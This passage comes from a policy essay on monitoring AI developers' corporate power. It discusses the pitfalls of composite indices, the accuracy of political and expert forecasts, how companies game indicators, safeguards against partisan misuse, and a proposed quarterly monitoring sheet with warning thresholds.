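| Average of all four scores | 7 | 4.5 |
| Average if the first three count as one | 5 | 6 |

Developer A looks worse when each measure counts equally, because the first three measure much the same thing. If those three count as one, Developer B looks worse. The OECD calls this double counting and suggests checking for highly correlated measures. It also warns against relying on correlation alone, because correlated measures can still describe different things.

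An average also lets a good score cancel a bad one. Developer B's modest lobbying partly hides that it has disabled its overseers. The handbook notes that a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, reduces such offsetting for low scores. That helps when low scores are bad, but it makes the problem worse on a scale where high scores mean danger. For example, scores of 9 and 1 have an ordinary average of 5 but a geometric mean of 3.

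Anyone who still wants a ranking should test whether the order stays the same under reasonable changes to the method. The OECD recommends adding and removing measures, trying different weights and reporting the range of results. A regulator should not decide how to treat a company based on a ranking that reverses when three similar measures are merged, as this one does.

The handbook describes a long argument over whether to combine indicators into a single number. Supporters value the attention a single number attracts, while opponents would keep the indicators separate because the weights used to combine them are arbitrary. For AI developers, separate indicators are the better choice. A single number helps to compare 172 countries, as Kaufmann's index does, but a reader can easily look through separate entries for half a dozen companies.

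### How accurate political forecasts are

Coup forecasts show how hard it is to give early warning of rare political events. The political scientists Andreas Beger and Michael Ward published coup forecasts for 2020 on the website Predictive Heuristics, using statistical models trained on data since 1960. They also ran test forecasts for 2010 to 2019, years whose outcomes were already known. Coup attempts occurred in about 1.2 per cent of the cases.

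The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.81, which means that if one case with a coup attempt and one without were picked at random, the model would give the first a higher risk about 81 per cent of the time. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how many alarms are correct, was only 0.047. That is roughly four times better than guessing, but averaged over different alarm thresholds, about 95 of every 100 alarms were false.

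The same forecasts can therefore look impressive or nearly useless depending on the measure. Anyone who advertises a warning system for AI companies should report what share of its alarms are false, because a system can rank companies well and still raise many false alarms.

Other projects forecast slower kinds of decline. *Varieties of Forecasts* estimates the risk that a country will move substantially towards authoritarian rule, which has happened in about 4 per cent of two-year periods, and reports good accuracy in tests. In January 2026, Vassallo, Philipp and colleagues published a method that compares the meaning of newspaper headlines with example headlines about coups, leaders who evade term limits and attacks on courts. According to the Barcelona School of Economics' summary, *Tracking Democratic Erosion in Real Time*, the method can separate higher-risk from lower-risk months relatively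 well across more than 170 countries.

A similar tool could search news about AI developers for dismissed overseers or dropped investigations. People would still need to check the results, as the researchers did for countries. The tool would also find more cases at companies that reporters follow closely, even if those companies had behaved no worse than others.

Models can also stop working. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) re-examined a well-known model of political instability. They found that it was most accurate for 1995–2004, the same years its creators had used to test it, and relatively poor for later years. They concluded that the causes of instability change over time. AI companies change much faster than countries, so a sign that works in 2026 may not work a few years later.

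Expert judgement has its own bias. Bright Line Watch, which surveys political scientists about American democracy, has asked them to forecast harmful events such as deadly violence over election results. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little examined 69 of these events whose outcomes were clear. The experts gave them an average probability of 45 per cent, but only 22 per cent happened. The experts with the lowest opinion of American democracy were the most pessimistic, and their forecasts were only slightly better than chance.

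Combining the forecasts helped considerably. Little's measure of error was the squared difference between the forecast and the result, so always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25 and perfect forecasts give 0.

| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Individual experts | 0.20 |
| Median of all experts | 0.17 |
| Individual experts, corrected for pessimism | 0.14 |
| Median, corrected for pessimism | 0.10 |

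The correction would probably work less well on new events, because Little seems to have fitted it to the same events he tested it on. Even without the correction, the experts' strongest warnings deserved attention. Of the 16 events to which the median expert gave more than a 75 per cent chance, 13 happened, compared with one of the 40 given less than 50 per cent.

People who monitor AI companies may well share this pessimism, because those most worried about corporate power are the most likely to volunteer. They also have no comparable record of past forecasts to correct it with. They can realistically aim to decide which companies to examine first, but not to predict which will escape accountability.

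### Gaming, partisan misuse and the penalty for openness

Once a company knows which signs observers watch, it can look better without changing its behavior. It can replace company donations with gifts from executives, or give lobbying work to policy staff who don't have to register as lobbyists. A developer that loses points for having no outside review can hire a friendly evaluator and limit what that evaluator sees.

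Observers should publish the signs but choose unpredictably which records to examine closely each year. Secret signs would be harder to game, but a company could not contest a judgement based on secret rules. Observers should also prefer signs that are hard to fake. Shortening the time a government needs to replace a supplier, for example, takes real changes to contracts and staffing, which benefit the public even if the company makes them only to improve its record.

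Partisan misuse, in which officials use the list as an excuse to punish critics, is more dangerous. The OECD handbook warns that people may misuse an index to support a policy they already want, and that the choice of weights can become a political dispute. Several precautions would make this harder:

1. Set the thresholds before looking at any company, and apply them to all developers on the same date.
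2. Include raters who disagree about politics and about the dangers of AI, and publish how far their ratings differ.
3. Give the company time to reply, and publish the reply beside the entry.
4. Treat a crossed threshold as a reason to ask questions, never as grounds for losing a contract or licence.

Raters can also ask themselves whether they would give the same score if a company they admired had done the same thing. Removing the company's name from a summary helps a little, though anyone who follows AI would recognise most of the cases.

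A count of known problems, like a count of redactions, can make a more open developer look worse. Suppose observers want to check for ten possible problems at two developers. Developer C lets them check for all ten, and they find four. Developer D lets them check for only two, and they find one. A simple count makes C look four times as bad, but D could have anywhere from one to nine of the problems, because eight were never checked.

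Statisticians often fill gaps in data with estimates based on similar cases, using methods such as those described in an OECD handbook. Such estimates are risky here because a company may withhold a fact to avoid looking bad. The OECD also cautions that giving more weight to reliable data can favour whatever is easy to measure. Raters should therefore record "unknown" as a separate result and note whether the company refused a request for the information or nobody had asked.

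### A monitoring sheet

Intelligence analysts have long used a method called indications and warning, in which they list in advance the events they would expect before a threat materialises. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to the related danger of people losing control of AI systems. A university or nonprofit could use the same method to track corporate power, keeping one sheet per developer and updating it every three months. That organisation should take no money from AI developers or their main investors.

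The thresholds below are starting points chosen by judgement, and users should revise them on a fixed schedule, not in the middle of a dispute.

| Sign | Data sources | Look closer when | Ask for an official inquiry when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpunished violations | Safety documents, enforcement notices, court records | A clear breach has brought no response for 12 months | The wait reaches 24 months, or a rival is penalised for the same conduct |
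| Disabled overseers | Dismissal notices, budgets, board announcements | One person examining the company loses their post or powers | A second does within a year, or evidence shows that the company sought it |
| Hidden capability | Risk reports, evaluators' statements, legislators' letters | Staff have used a model for three months and no public authority knows | The company twice refuses confidential access to a public authority |
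| Dependence | Contracts, procurement databases, staffing records | Replacing the supplier would take longer than its notice period | The gap exceeds 12 months and the supplier adds political conditions |
| Special treatment | Published waivers, exemptions and subsidies | The company's share rises for two years while rivals' shares fall | It also supplied the text of a rule that favours it |
| Pressure on critics and staff | Court filings, exit contracts, recipients' accounts | A demand goes well beyond the dispute, or a contract restricts speech about risks | The company enforces either one after an objection |
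| Officials with stakes | Financial disclosures, ethics waivers | An official keeps a stake in a company their work affects | The official takes part in a decision specific to that company |
| Election money | Federal and state filings, records of bills | One legislator becomes the main target over an AI bill | AI bills fall sharply where the money went, while other technology bills do not |

Total lobbying spending and the number of former officials on staff can go on the sheet as background, without thresholds. Conditions that affect every developer, such as an election commission without a quorum, belong on a separate page. Kaufmann describes a diagnostic tool, tried in five European Union countries, that similarly separates business pressure from the weaknesses that make capture easier.

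Each entry should include the date, the source, the best innocent explanation and what would show that explanation to be wrong. The sheet should also record resistance to the company, so that it shows when checks worked as well as when warning signs appeared. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *DEED ACE Codebook* (2025), a guide for researchers who log events in which democracies weaken, has separate categories for checks on the executive by courts, legislatures, the civil service and lower levels of government. A sheet for AI developers could use similar categories for rulings against the company, laws passed over its opposition and investigations that changed its conduct.

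Entries with the same cause should count as one. If one lawsuit leads to both broad subpoenas and a bill that legislators abandon, the subpoenas and the bill count as one episode until evidence shows otherwise. Two unrelated signs that reach the "look closer" level would justify publicly asking the company for an explanation. A single sign at the highest level would justify asking a legislature or regulator to investigate.

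Raters should also make forecasts they can check soon, such as the chance that a regulator will decide a particular case by June 2027. Comparing these forecasts with the results would show within a few years whether the raters are too pessimistic, long before anyone knows whether a developer has escaped accountability. Publishing the median forecast would reduce the influence of the most pessimistic rater.

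Halden would have reached the first threshold for dependence as soon as the state dismissed its claims staff, before there was an audit bill to influence. The state could have responded by negotiating a two-year notice period and keeping a few experienced claims officers. Those precautions would have been sensible even if the alarm about Halden's political power had proved false.
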